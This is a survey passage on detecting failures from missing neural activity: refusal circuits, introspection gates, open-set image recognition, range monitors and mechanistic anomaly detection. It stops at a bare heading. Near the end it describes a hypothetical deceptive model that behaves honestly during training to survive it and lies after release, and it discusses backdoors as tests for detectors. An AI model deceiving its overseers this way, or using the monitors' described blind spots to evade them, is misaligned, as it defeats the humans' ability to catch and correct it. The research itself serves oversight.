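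The default can also switch off when it shouldn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, calls this a "misfire", in which recognising a name is enough to switch off the refusal.

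When a user asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the "known answer" features stayed inactive and the model declined to answer.

| Question about | Known-entity features | "Can't answer" features | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Active | Inactive or weak | Correct answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Suppressed | Made-up answer |
| Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |

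This circuit is hard to turn into a simple alarm. An alarm triggered by inactive known-entity features would go off for Batson, where the model behaved well, and one triggered by inactive "can't answer" features would go off for Jordan, where the answer was right. In the Karpathy case, the model answered although its known-entity features were only weakly active. A monitor could look for this combination, which would count as an absence signal because the features are less active than they normally are when the model answers. But this is one case, and Lindsey and colleagues didn't measure how often the features are equally weak when an answer is right.

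### Known and unknown names in other models

A few months before the Claude study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had looked for similar features in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched a set of SAEs for latents that separated the two groups, using this score:

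score = (share of known names on which the latent is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

Researchers scored each latent by subtracting its activity on unknown names from its activity on known names, then looked for the one with the highest score across all four types of name. They reversed the subtraction to find a latent for unknown names. The first latent is active for "Yellow Submarine" and the second for "Turquoise Submarine", an invented song. The best latents of both kinds were in the middle layers.

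The score also measures how much more often a latent is inactive on unknown names than on known ones, but not how strongly its inactivity indicates an unknown name. A latent that is active on 60% of known names and no unknown ones scores 0.6, and so does one that is active on 98% of known names and 38% of unknown ones. For the first latent, inactivity is 2.5 times as likely on an unknown name as on a known one (1/0.4). For the second, it is 31 times as likely (0.62/0.02). Someone building an absence signal should therefore choose latents by this ratio rather than by the score.

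Ferrando and colleagues found that the latents affect the models' behaviour. Increasing the unknown-name latent made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question in a set of 100 about unknown names. Removing that latent's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Increasing the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly. The SAEs came from the version of the model without chat training, so chat training probably reused a distinction the model had already learned.

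The latents also affect attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some of these heads normally fetch facts from a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Increasing the unknown-name latent reduced this attention even for familiar names, so an unfamiliar name seems to suppress the step that looks up facts.

In both studies, models distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, and this affects whether they answer. Ferrando and colleagues show that models have separate latents for familiar and unfamiliar names, and the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced explains why the activity of one might rise as the other's falls.

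Neither pair of features directly measures whether an answer is true. Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of coming errors and found a different latent in an older Gemma chat model. It is active in text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732. The latent is more active before errors, so it is a presence signal, and it isn't accurate enough to use alone.

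Other models may not have the same default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. Refusals had a clear internal signature, but Kazei found no concentrated feature for made-up answers, which looked like the model's ordinary attempt to answer with the fact missing.

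This model seems to answer by default and refuse only as an exception, whereas Claude does the reverse. Pushing the model's activity away from refusal turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers intact. The refusal feature would presumably be inactive before both right and wrong answers, so its inactivity would be of little use in predicting which was coming. A developer would have to check whether each new model answers or refuses by default.

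Kazei also tested whether Qwen's activations predicted a correct answer better than the question alone did. A probe on the activations was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that used only features of the question, such as its wording and topic, and this difference was within the noise. A monitor for missing knowledge could therefore look successful while mostly detecting difficult questions.

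### Injected concepts and silenced gates

The clearest example of a language model responding to missing activity comes from an experiment using concept injection, in which researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, directly to a model's activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this method in 2025 to test what he called introspective awareness. After the injection, he asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false positives.

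Macar and colleagues studied how this works inside a model, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google. To make a vector for bread, they recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They added the vector at layer 37 of 62 and used a second model to judge the responses.

Across 500 concepts, Gemma reported an injected thought in 38% of trials with an injection, and never in trials without one. The rate in injection trials ranged from 0% for silk, mirrors and irony to 100% for garlic.

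The absence of false positives depended on the prompt. Macar and colleagues used trial numbers from 1 to 10 in their prompts. When the prompt said "Trial 30" instead, the model reliably claimed to detect a thought about apples. False positives were also more common when the prompt hinted at what an injected thought would feel like or didn't mention injections at all.

To find the circuit, the researchers used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation using interpretable features. They ranked the features by how strongly they pushed the model towards answering "No" rather than "Yes", and called the top 200 gates. The gates are typically most active when there is no injection, and become less active as the injection gets stronger. Many also respond to ordinary text that leads up to a "no", such as "I can't say".

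Other features, called evidence carriers, do the opposite. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others respond to many concepts. The sequence of events appears to be:

1. The injected vector activates evidence carriers in the next few layers.
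2. The evidence carriers suppress the gates in later layers.
3. With the gates quiet, the default "No" loses its support, and the model can report a thought.

In the main test of this account, Macar and colleagues set the gates to the level they would have had without the injection. They say they "ablated" the gates, which normally means switching something off, but this restored the gates' activity because the injection had suppressed it. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, even though the injected vector was still there.

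They also tried the reverse on prompts without an injection, setting the gates to the low levels that an injection would have caused. The model then claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Low gate activity is therefore enough to cause some reports, though fewer than a real injection causes.

Restoring the uninjected levels of the features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference to detection, and copying their injected levels into normal prompts produced almost no reports. The model's answer seems to depend much more on the loss of support for "No" than on new support for "Yes".

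This circuit is somewhat encouraging for people who want to build absence signals. The evidence carriers are presence signals, but there are hundreds of thousands of them, each with only a small effect. Macar and colleagues had to return about 441,000 of them to their uninjected levels to cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but got a bigger reduction from at most 200 gates. If many different problems suppress the same few features, monitoring those features may be easier than listing every problem.

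A gate might also reveal injections that the model doesn't report. The top-ranked gate's activity fell as the injection got stronger (a correlation of −0.85), but it was only weakly correlated with whether the model reported the injection (−0.23). When Macar and colleagues removed the model's general tendency to refuse requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. So the model often had usable information about injections it didn't report.

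However, Macar and colleagues didn't test the gates as a monitor, so they have no AUROC or false positive rate. A gate that responds when a "no" is coming would presumably be inactive on most ordinary text, so its inactivity would be informative only after a question the model normally answers with "no". Detecting an injected thought about bread is also different from detecting unsafe behaviour. Macar and colleagues write that it's uncertain whether better reports about injections would extend to other internal states, such as deception.

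### How training creates the default

Macar and colleagues compared Gemma with its base version, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The base version generated a report of an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. After assistant training, the detection rate was about the same, but there were no false positives. This training seems to have made the model reliably answer "No" when nothing was injected, so a different answer became informative. The gates' characteristic response to injections was also much weaker in the base version.

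To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses, OLMo reported thoughts less often with an injection than without one. The ability appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

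Macar and colleagues then ran their own training on 5,000 such pairs. With DPO, the detection rate rose to 14 percentage points above the false positive rate. When they trained the model only on the better response in each pair, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false positive rate. When they shuffled which response counted as better, the two rates were almost equal. The comparison between better and worse responses therefore seems essential, although they don't know how it produces the gates.

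A monitor that used gates like these would depend on the details of the model's training. If the developer changed the preference training, the default might weaken, and the monitor would need a new baseline.

### Other evidence on disturbed activity

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, criticise this work for relying on transcoders and for using a model to judge free-form responses. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation, and the judge may make mistakes. They designed a test that avoids both problems. The researchers inject a concept at one of ten labelled words in the prompt, or nowhere, and the model must give the right label or answer "none".

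The researchers ran the test on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. The models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. In each model, the researchers found a group of 32 attention heads that affected whether the model reported a position at all. Returning these heads to their uninjected state made the model answer "none" more often.

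This supports the idea that a gate controls the report. It is weaker evidence that the gate works by going silent, because an injection could change the list of numbers a head outputs without making the numbers smaller overall. Macar and colleagues found no individual attention head that mattered much in their version of the task.

Zou and colleagues also found that false reports depended heavily on the format of the answer labels. The Llama model correctly answered "none" in 97% of uninjected trials when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but in only 13% when they were digits in a shuffled order. A monitor that relied on a model's own reports would need testing in every format it might encounter.

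*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but raises a more philosophical objection, that they may merely be reacting to an irregularity rather than representing their own states. This distinction matters a great deal for claims about introspection but less for a monitor, which only needs the reaction to be reliable.

In all these experiments, the researchers added something to the model, and activity elsewhere went down. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, removed activity directly. While eight models read a sentence, the researchers set a random share of the numbers in every layer to zero and scaled up the rest, a procedure called dropout. They then asked the models whether anything had disturbed the sentence.

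Without a disturbance, no model answered "Yes" more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest dropout that still let the models answer simple questions, most answered "Yes" at least 66% of the time. OLMo could tell which of two sentences had been disturbed even before it was trained as an assistant, although it got much better at this later. This ability therefore appears earlier than the ability to detect injected concepts.

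The models weren't responding specifically to missing activity. At the strongest setting, most of them answered "Yes" at least 95.9% of the time when random noise was added, which removes nothing. Only two of the eight models, both from the Qwen family, showed signs of telling dropout from noise without being given examples. Dropout also removes a large share of the activity in every layer at once, whereas an absence signal has to work when only a few expected features are inactive and everything else is normal.

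## New objects in images and the features they fail to activate

Dropout removes activity from a network artificially. An unfamiliar object may have a similar effect, because a network that never learned to recognise the object may have few features that respond to it. Image classifiers are convenient for testing this idea because researchers can train them on some kinds of object and test them on others, so they know exactly which images are new. Although a new object isn't unsafe in itself, the classifier will always mislabel it, because it can only choose from the classes it was trained on.

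Open-set recognition aims to detect such objects. It is useful for identifying wildlife, since biologists discover new species every year, and for self-driving cars, which may encounter unfamiliar vehicles such as electric unicycles. In simple data, a new class often stands out as an outlier. For example, if a classifier were trained on two species of iris, a third with much shorter petals would be easy to detect. Searching for outliers among a deep network's activations has worked less well. In 2021, Vaze and colleagues found that the largest logit of a well-trained classifier indicated new classes about as well as the scores from more elaborate methods.

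Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that the largest logit helps identify new objects mainly because familiar features are missing from the image, rather than because the network detects anything new. Their 2022 paper was the first to directly test whether missing activity explains why a detector works.

### How the maximum logit works

The network first turns an image into a list of activations *z* in its second-to-last layer. It also has a list of weights for each class, learned in training. The logit for class *k* is the weighted sum:

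logit(*k*) = *w*ₖ₁*z*₁ + *w*ₖ₂*z*₂ + *w*ₖ₃*z*₃ + …

The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and the detector raises an alarm if that logit is below a threshold.

Suppose a network is trained to recognize only dogs and boats, and has three features, for fur, snouts and hulls. The weights for "dog" are 1, 2 and −1, and the weights for "boat" are −1, −1 and 2. The table shows what happens when the network receives a photo of a dog and then one of a cat, an animal absent from its training data.

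| Photo | Fur | Snout | Hull | "Dog" logit | "Boat" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | −6 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −4 |

The network classifies both images as "dog", but the dog logit is lower for the cat because its face barely activates the snout feature. An alarm triggered by a dog logit below 7 would flag the cat image.

A more common measure of confidence, the maximum softmax probability, would miss it. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between logits. The network would give "dog" a probability above 99.9% for both photos.

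The maximum logit uses the network's own answer to determine which features should be active. If the answer is "dog", the weights for "dog" identify those features. However, the answer comes from the same activations that the detector is checking. The detector compares a new object with the known class it most resembles.

### Fewer active features

Some evidence for the hypothesis already existed. Vaze and colleagues had trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured the norm of its activations. The norm is the overall size of the list:

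‖*z*‖ = √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + *z*₃² + …)

Images from the other four classes had much smaller feature norms. Another group found the same with a different network and training method. But a small norm could mean either that a few features have collapsed or that all of them are slightly weaker.

Dietterich and Guyer therefore counted the features whose activation exceeded a threshold, again using six known classes and four new ones. At a threshold of 1, images of known classes activated about 10 features on average, and images of new classes about 6. Images of new classes activated fewer features at every threshold except the lowest.

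This shows that new objects activate fewer features, but the missing features might have responded to the background rather than the object. To check, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and kept seven others as new, including cats, buses and sofas. They then made a copy of each photo in which only the object was heavily blurred, and measured how much the blurring changed each feature:

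blurring effect = activation on the original − activation on the blurred copy

The effect is positive when the feature responds to something on the object, and negative when the feature becomes more active as the object's details disappear. Hesse and colleagues later studied such encoded absences. Dietterich and Guyer averaged the effect over all images of a class and treated averages between −0.02 and 0.02 as neutral. They sorted the remaining features by whether their weight counts for or against the class.

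| | Weight counts for the class | Weight counts against the class |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring lowers the activation | Positive presence | Negative presence |
| Blurring raises the activation | Positive absence | Negative absence |

A snout detector is a positive presence feature for dogs. A feature that activates when there is no snout and counts against "dog" is a negative absence feature. Both lower the "dog" logit when the snout disappears, so the hypothesis predicts that these two types will cause most of the fall in the logit on new objects.

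The clearest case was image 838, which had the lowest maximum logit of the 857 images of new objects. Dietterich and Guyer compared each feature's contribution to the logit with its average contribution on known objects, and added up the shortfalls by type:

| Feature type | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|
| Positive presence | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | 0.050 |

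Positive presence features caused about 83% of the total. Image 838 is the most extreme example, but the pattern was similar across all 857 images. These features explained nearly all of the variation in how new an image seemed, and the detector was most accurate where their shortfall was largest. It could not detect new objects that activated a known class's features *more* strongly than a typical member of the class does.

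The breakdown's four totals leave out neutral features. A hull detector, for example, is neutral for dogs because blurring a dog doesn't affect it. If a new object lowered the "dog" logit by activating the hull detector, the totals wouldn't include that drop. The experiment therefore shows that missing familiar features matter a lot, but it doesn't fully measure the effect of features that the new object activates.

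### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions they derived from the hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit would work better than the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. They compared these two measures and the maximum softmax probability on several image collections. The table gives the AUROC for telling new classes from known ones.

| Images | Known / new classes | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
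|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier new classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing on most of these tests. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) had similar trouble with it in *ReAct*, reporting an average AUROC of 0.555 for one ImageNet network and 0.710 for another. They blamed the large number of classes, which makes it hard to estimate how each one's activations vary. That can't be the whole explanation, because the distance also did badly with only six classes.

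The result fits the familiarity hypothesis but isn't strong evidence for it, because the two scores differ in more than whether they test for missing activity. The maximum logit also weights features by their relevance to each class, which Dietterich and Guyer describe as its key advantage.

Their second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make it seem new, which they tested by reusing the blurred photos. The detector's AUROC for separating clear photos of known objects from clear photos of new ones was 0.671, and it fell to 0.540 when the known objects were blurred. A detector that relies on missing features may raise a false alarm for a known object that is partly hidden, such as a dog behind a fence.

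The third prediction was that training on additional objects would improve detection, because the network would learn more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer took ten known classes and ten new ones from CIFAR-100, and in one version also trained the network on the remaining 80 classes. The detector still used only the logits of the ten known classes. The additional training raised its AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

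The features became more specialised. After ordinary training, most of them were active on 30% to 50% of the images of known classes, and none on fewer than 20%. After training with the additional classes, many were active less often, and a few were almost never active. A feature that is rarely active overall may still be active on nearly every image of a dog, so its inactivity on an image that the network classifies as a dog can be informative. This is a good reason to define expected features separately for each kind of input.

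It's less clear how far the gain would carry over to truly strange objects. Dietterich and Guyer picked all the classes at random from one collection, so the 80 additional classes probably included some similar to the new ones.

### Familiar things that hide new ones

Dietterich and Guyer expected another failure, which they didn't test, when a new object appears beside a familiar one. In a photo of a dog next to an unknown animal, the dog would activate all the usual dog features, so the dog logit would be high and the detector wouldn't flag the photo. They suggested finding each object in the image first and scoring it separately. They also predicted that an attacker could easily alter an image of a new object to raise one logit and avoid detection.

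*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, a later paper by Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, reports a failure similar to the first of these. They trained one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then tested each on new species at seven distances from the known ones in the tree of life. Detection generally became easier with distance, but it got worse at the greatest distance, where the new images showed plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that this is because plants often appeared in the background of the bird and insect photos used for training.

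New species were hardest to detect when they belonged to the same genus as a known one. For these species, the maximum logit had an AUROC of only 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap". A new species of warbler has nearly all the features that the network has learned for warblers, so hardly any are missing. For birds, a training method that discouraged features shared between related species raised the AUROC to 0.699, but it made distantly related species harder to detect.

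The same problem could affect monitors of language models. If a model handled a request almost normally but went wrong at one step, most of the expected features would still be active, so a monitor would have to check the few features involved in that step.

A detector can fail because the network's activations contain no sign that the object is new, or because the score doesn't reflect a sign that is there. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, proposed distinguishing these cases by training a separate "oracle" classifier on the activations, using labelled examples of both known and new classes. If the oracle can separate known classes from new ones, the information is present and the score needs improving; if it can't, the network needs better features. Garrepalli tested several leading methods this way and concluded that both the features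 and the scores needed work.

Dietterich and Guyer suspect that some of this is unavoidable, since a network can only learn features for the variation in its training data. They compare this limit to a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats later ignored a rod held in the direction they had never seen.

### Unusually high activations

ReAct seems at first to contradict the familiarity hypothesis. Sun and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifier on out-of-distribution images, including nature photographs, scenes and textures. Average activation was nearly the same for every unit in the second-to-last layer on ImageNet images, but on the unfamiliar images it varied widely from unit to unit, and some units became far more active than normal.

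High activations in unrelated units can make a network confident about an object that wasn't in its training data. Suppose an ordinary image activates ten relevant features at 0.8 each, all with a weight of 1, so the logit is 8. A new object activates only five of these features at 0.8, which contributes 4, but it also activates an unrelated unit at 4, again with a weight of 1. The logit is still 8, so it can't be used to detect that five features are missing.

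Sun and colleagues' remedy is to cap every activation at a limit *c* before computing the logits:

capped activation = min(*z*, *c*)

They set *c* so that 90% of activations on familiar images fall below it, which gave a limit of 1 in their network. In the example, this limit cuts the unrelated unit's activation from 4 to 1 and the new object's logit from 8 to 5, while the ordinary image's logit stays at 8.

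They then computed the energy score, log(*e*^logit₁ + *e*^logit₂ + …), which is close to the maximum logit when one logit is much higher than the rest. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images would trigger a false alarm. The cap reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed from 58.4% to 31.4%, and raised the average AUROC from 0.862 to 0.930. The paper calls this share a false positive rate because it treats "familiar" as the positive result. The cap also reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 75.1% to 73.8%.

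ReAct discards the high activations instead of using them to detect new objects, and the detector still flags images with low scores. The result therefore doesn't refute the idea that missing features carry the signal, but it does show that new objects can add unexpected activity as well as remove expected activity. When both happen at once, a score that sums all the activity may not change.

Sun and colleagues think the high activations come partly from batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each activation using its average and spread on the training images. Those figures are wrong for unfamiliar images. When they used figures from the unfamiliar images instead, the high activations disappeared, and the AUROC on the nature photographs rose from 0.900 to 0.996. An operator couldn't normally do this, because it requires a batch of images already known to be unfamiliar. Networks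 with other kinds of normalisation also behaved irregularly, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

### What larger tests found

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared many of these methods on networks trained to be as accurate as possible. ReAct no longer helped, and adding it to the maximum logit lowered the average AUROC from 0.944 to 0.933 on six small-scale tests and from 0.793 to 0.789 on a larger-scale set. The best cap also varied between sets of test images. The high activations may therefore be more of a problem in some networks than a general property of unfamiliar images.

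The maximum logit and the energy score were the most reliable methods overall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both methods being sensitive to the size of the activations, which was larger for known images in their tests. But for new classes in the large-scale tests, the maximum logit and the maximum softmax probability had the same average AUROC, 0.807. The maximum logit's advantage came from images that showed familiar classes in unfamiliar ways, such as drawings or corrupted photos. So the size of the activations seems to help less with new classes than the earlier results suggested.

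Wang and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on examples of unfamiliar images. Its average AUROC was nearly perfect on the small tests, at 0.986. On a larger set of tests, it scored 0.789 with one source of training examples and 0.715 with another, while a network without this training scored 0.827. The researchers' analysis suggests that outlier exposure did well on the small tests because the training examples resembled the test images. This supports the case for learning only from normal behaviour, at least when nobody knows what the problems will look like.

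Two other findings matter for building a monitor. New classes hardly changed the activity in the network's early layers, presumably because a new animal has edges and textures like any other. The differences appeared only in later layers. Images from a very different source, such as photos of house numbers, could produce unusual activity in the early layers and more normal activity in the later ones.

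The training method also affects how well the signal works. Mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels, lowered the maximum logit's average AUROC on the six small-scale tests from 0.944 to 0.866, although it hardly changed the score on the small-scale tests that used new classes. Like the gates that Macar and colleagues found, this signal depends on choices that developers make for other reasons.

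### Adding evidence of novelty

A detector could also look directly for what is new in an image. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) argue in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* that detectors based on familiarity consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network doesn't represent. Such an anomaly activates no feature that would reveal it, so Sivaprasad and Fritz look for parts of the image that the network's computation doesn't account for.

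Their method treats one class of images as normal and everything else as anomalous. A familiarity score measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the two most similar normal images. For the second score, they use a B-cos network, a design whose whole computation on a given image can be written as a single list of weights. The list shows which parts of the image the network used. The novelty score compares the list with the image:

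novelty = 1 − cos(angle between the list of weights and the image)

When the two have the same pattern, their cosine is 1, so the novelty is zero. The novelty increases when the image contains material that the weights don't match. The final anomaly score is a weighted sum of the two.

Adding novelty helped in some cases but not others. It raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.91 when dogs were normal and wolves were the anomalies, but accuracy stayed at 0.83 when trucks were normal and pickup trucks were the anomalies. Sivaprasad and Fritz report that the method missed up to 40% fewer anomalies than familiarity alone, but they used the correct answers to choose the alarm thresholds, so an operator would probably see a smaller improvement. The paper gives an average AUROC of 0.953 across eight datasets, but the individual results average 0.946, compared with 0.939 for the best earlier method.

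Their tests on photos of manufactured products suggest another solution, which is to read features locally. A scratch on a product leaves almost every familiar feature in place, so it is hard to detect from the image as a whole. The combined method had an AUROC of 0.893 on these defects. An older method, PatchCore, reached 0.991 by comparing small patches of the image with normal patches. The expected features are missing at the scratch itself, so a local reading can detect the defect by their absence, much as Dietterich and Guyer proposed for photos with several objects.

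### COSTARR and the features a class ignores

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose the attenuation hypothesis to explain why the maximum logit overlooks novelty. When a network computes the logit for "dog", it multiplies most features by weights near zero, because those features matter only for other classes. An unknown object may activate them in unusual ways, but this has almost no effect on the logit.

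Their method uses the features both before and after this weighting. Let *F* be the list of features and *H* the list of the same features multiplied by the weights for the predicted class. The method joins them into one long list *C* and compares it with the average list *μ* for correctly classified training images of that class:

similarity = ½ × (1 + cos(angle between *C* and *μ*))

It then multiplies the similarity by the maximum logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A low result triggers the alarm.

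For one ImageNet class, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared 40 known images with unknown images that the network had confidently assigned to the same class. The average logits were close (8.96 for known images and 8.14 for unknown images), but the average COSTARR scores were much further apart (0.65 and 0.37).

They tested the method on five networks and four collections of unknown images. The main measure was overall accuracy at a threshold chosen beforehand on separate data, counting both correct classifications of known images and rejections of unknown ones. COSTARR was the most accurate method in all 20 combinations of network and collection. With Hiera-H, one of the newer networks, and the NINCO collection, its accuracy was 0.788, compared with 0.723 for the maximum logit. The maximum softmax probability also beat the maximum logit in 18 of the 20 combinations. That doesn't directly contradict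 the earlier AUROC results, because this measure also depends on the scores of known images that the network misclassifies.

It's less certain that the ignored features explain COSTARR's success. Rabinowitz and colleagues used a related measure to test versions of the method with parts removed. The table gives the results for NINCO.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
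| Similarity of weighted features (*H*) only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of unweighted features (*F*) only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

In ResNet-50, the weighted features alone did very badly, and including the unweighted ones helped a lot. In Hiera-H, the weighted features alone were almost as good as the full method. Most of the improvement there seems to come from comparing the whole pattern with the class average instead of adding everything up into a logit. This comparison doesn't distinguish missing features from additional ones, because both change the pattern.

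Rabinowitz and colleagues also question the evidence from feature norms. Some studies found that unknown images have smaller norms than known ones, but PostMax, the leading method before COSTARR, relies on unknown images having larger norms. Even within one network, some known classes have larger norms than the unknown images and others smaller. A low norm alone is therefore not a reliable sign of an unknown image, and a monitor would need a separate baseline for each class.

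Many of the older results also rely on test sets in which some supposedly new images show known classes. According to an audit that Rabinowitz and colleagues cite, over 40% of a widely used set of "new" classes for ImageNet overlaps with the known classes. Dietterich and Guyer used this set for their two ImageNet tests. The audit found the same problem in 59.5% of Places and 20% of Textures, two collections that Sun and colleagues used. When a detector correctly classifies one of these mislabelled images as familiar, the test counts it as an error, so detectors usually score better on clean tests. NINCO was designed to avoid this overlap.

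### Range monitors

The methods so far combine many features into one score. A range monitor checks each neuron separately. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) build one in *Outside the Box* by running the training images through a network and recording each neuron's lowest and highest values for each class. The ranges for a class form its "box". For a new image, the monitor looks up the box for the class the network predicts and raises an alarm if any neuron is outside its range.

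In their worked example, five training images of one class produce these readings on two neurons:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.39 |

The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new image with a reading of 0.02 on the first neuron would set off the alarm if its reading on the second were 0.10, which is too low, or 0.50, which is too high.

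A single box can include a lot of empty space if a class contains several distinct groups of images. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort each class's readings into clusters and give each cluster its own box. The monitor accepts an image if it fits any of these boxes. Checking an image takes less than a millisecond on a laptop, even when the monitor reads several layers.

The monitor never raises an alarm on its own training images, but other normal images can fall just outside a range, and the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of neurons. An operator can reduce this risk by enlarging the boxes. In a test on handwritten digits with five known and five new classes, enlarging them by a factor of 0.09 removed all the false alarms, though larger boxes also cause the monitor to miss more new digits.

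*SHELS* (2022), a later method, compares an image's features with the average for each known class instead of with a range. It treats the image as new if the similarity is more than one standard deviation below normal. If similarities follow a bell curve, about 16% of normal images would fall below that limit, so the rule would suit a system that can tolerate many false alarms.

Range monitors could provide unusually clear evidence about absence signals, because every alarm comes from a particular neuron whose activation was either too low or too high. Henzinger and colleagues don't report low and high alarms separately, so their results can't show how many new objects the monitor caught because of missing activity.

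A range monitor can detect missing activity only in neurons that were active on every training image in the cluster. In the example above, the first neuron was inactive on three of the five training images, so its range starts at zero. In a network that sets negative values to zero, that neuron's value can never fall below the range. A single unusual training image can have the same effect, because one reading of zero extends the range to zero. To cover more neurons, an operator could ignore the lowest 1% of training readings when setting the lower limit, but this would cause some false alarms.

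## Language models that depart from normal processing

An image classifier always mislabels a new kind of object. A language model can go wrong less visibly, by giving an ordinary answer to an ordinary question for an unusual reason. In mechanistic anomaly detection, developers try to catch this by learning how a model produces its answers on trusted inputs, then flagging any answer it produces in another way. The model may stop using its normal features, start using new ones, or both, so a detector can succeed without measuring missing activity.

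### Ordinary answers for unusual reasons

The idea comes from the 2022 post about the diamond in the vault, which Paul Christiano wrote for ARC. It also has a general form. Let *f*(*x*) be a number that describes the model's output on an input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. On trusted inputs, this number varies around an average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*′, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

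*f*(*x*′) − E[*f*]

has the same causes as the variation on trusted inputs. If much of it has a different cause, the detector raises an alarm.

In one of ARC's examples for language models, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it hasn't learned the right one, or because it represents the character as ignorant. The text could be identical in both cases, but a detector trained on the first kind should flag the second.

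The main safety argument concerns deception. A model with a goal its developers never intended might answer honestly during training because honest answers help it survive training. Its answers would vary only with what it believes is true. If it began to lie after release, its answers would also vary with what each lie could achieve. ARC hopes that a detector could pick up this second source of variation, so that the developer could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case without fully understanding the mechanism behind the lie.

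It's hard to say what counts as the normal reason for a model's behavior, and ARC admits it has no adequate definition of an explanation. A detector using a narrow definition would flag every harmless novelty. One using a broad definition could miss a betrayal, because a model that had always behaved well to gain influence would arguably betray its users for the same reason.

ARC suggested backdoors as a simpler test. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers who install a backdoor themselves know which inputs use the unusual mechanism, so they can check whether a detector finds those inputs.

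### Alice and Bob

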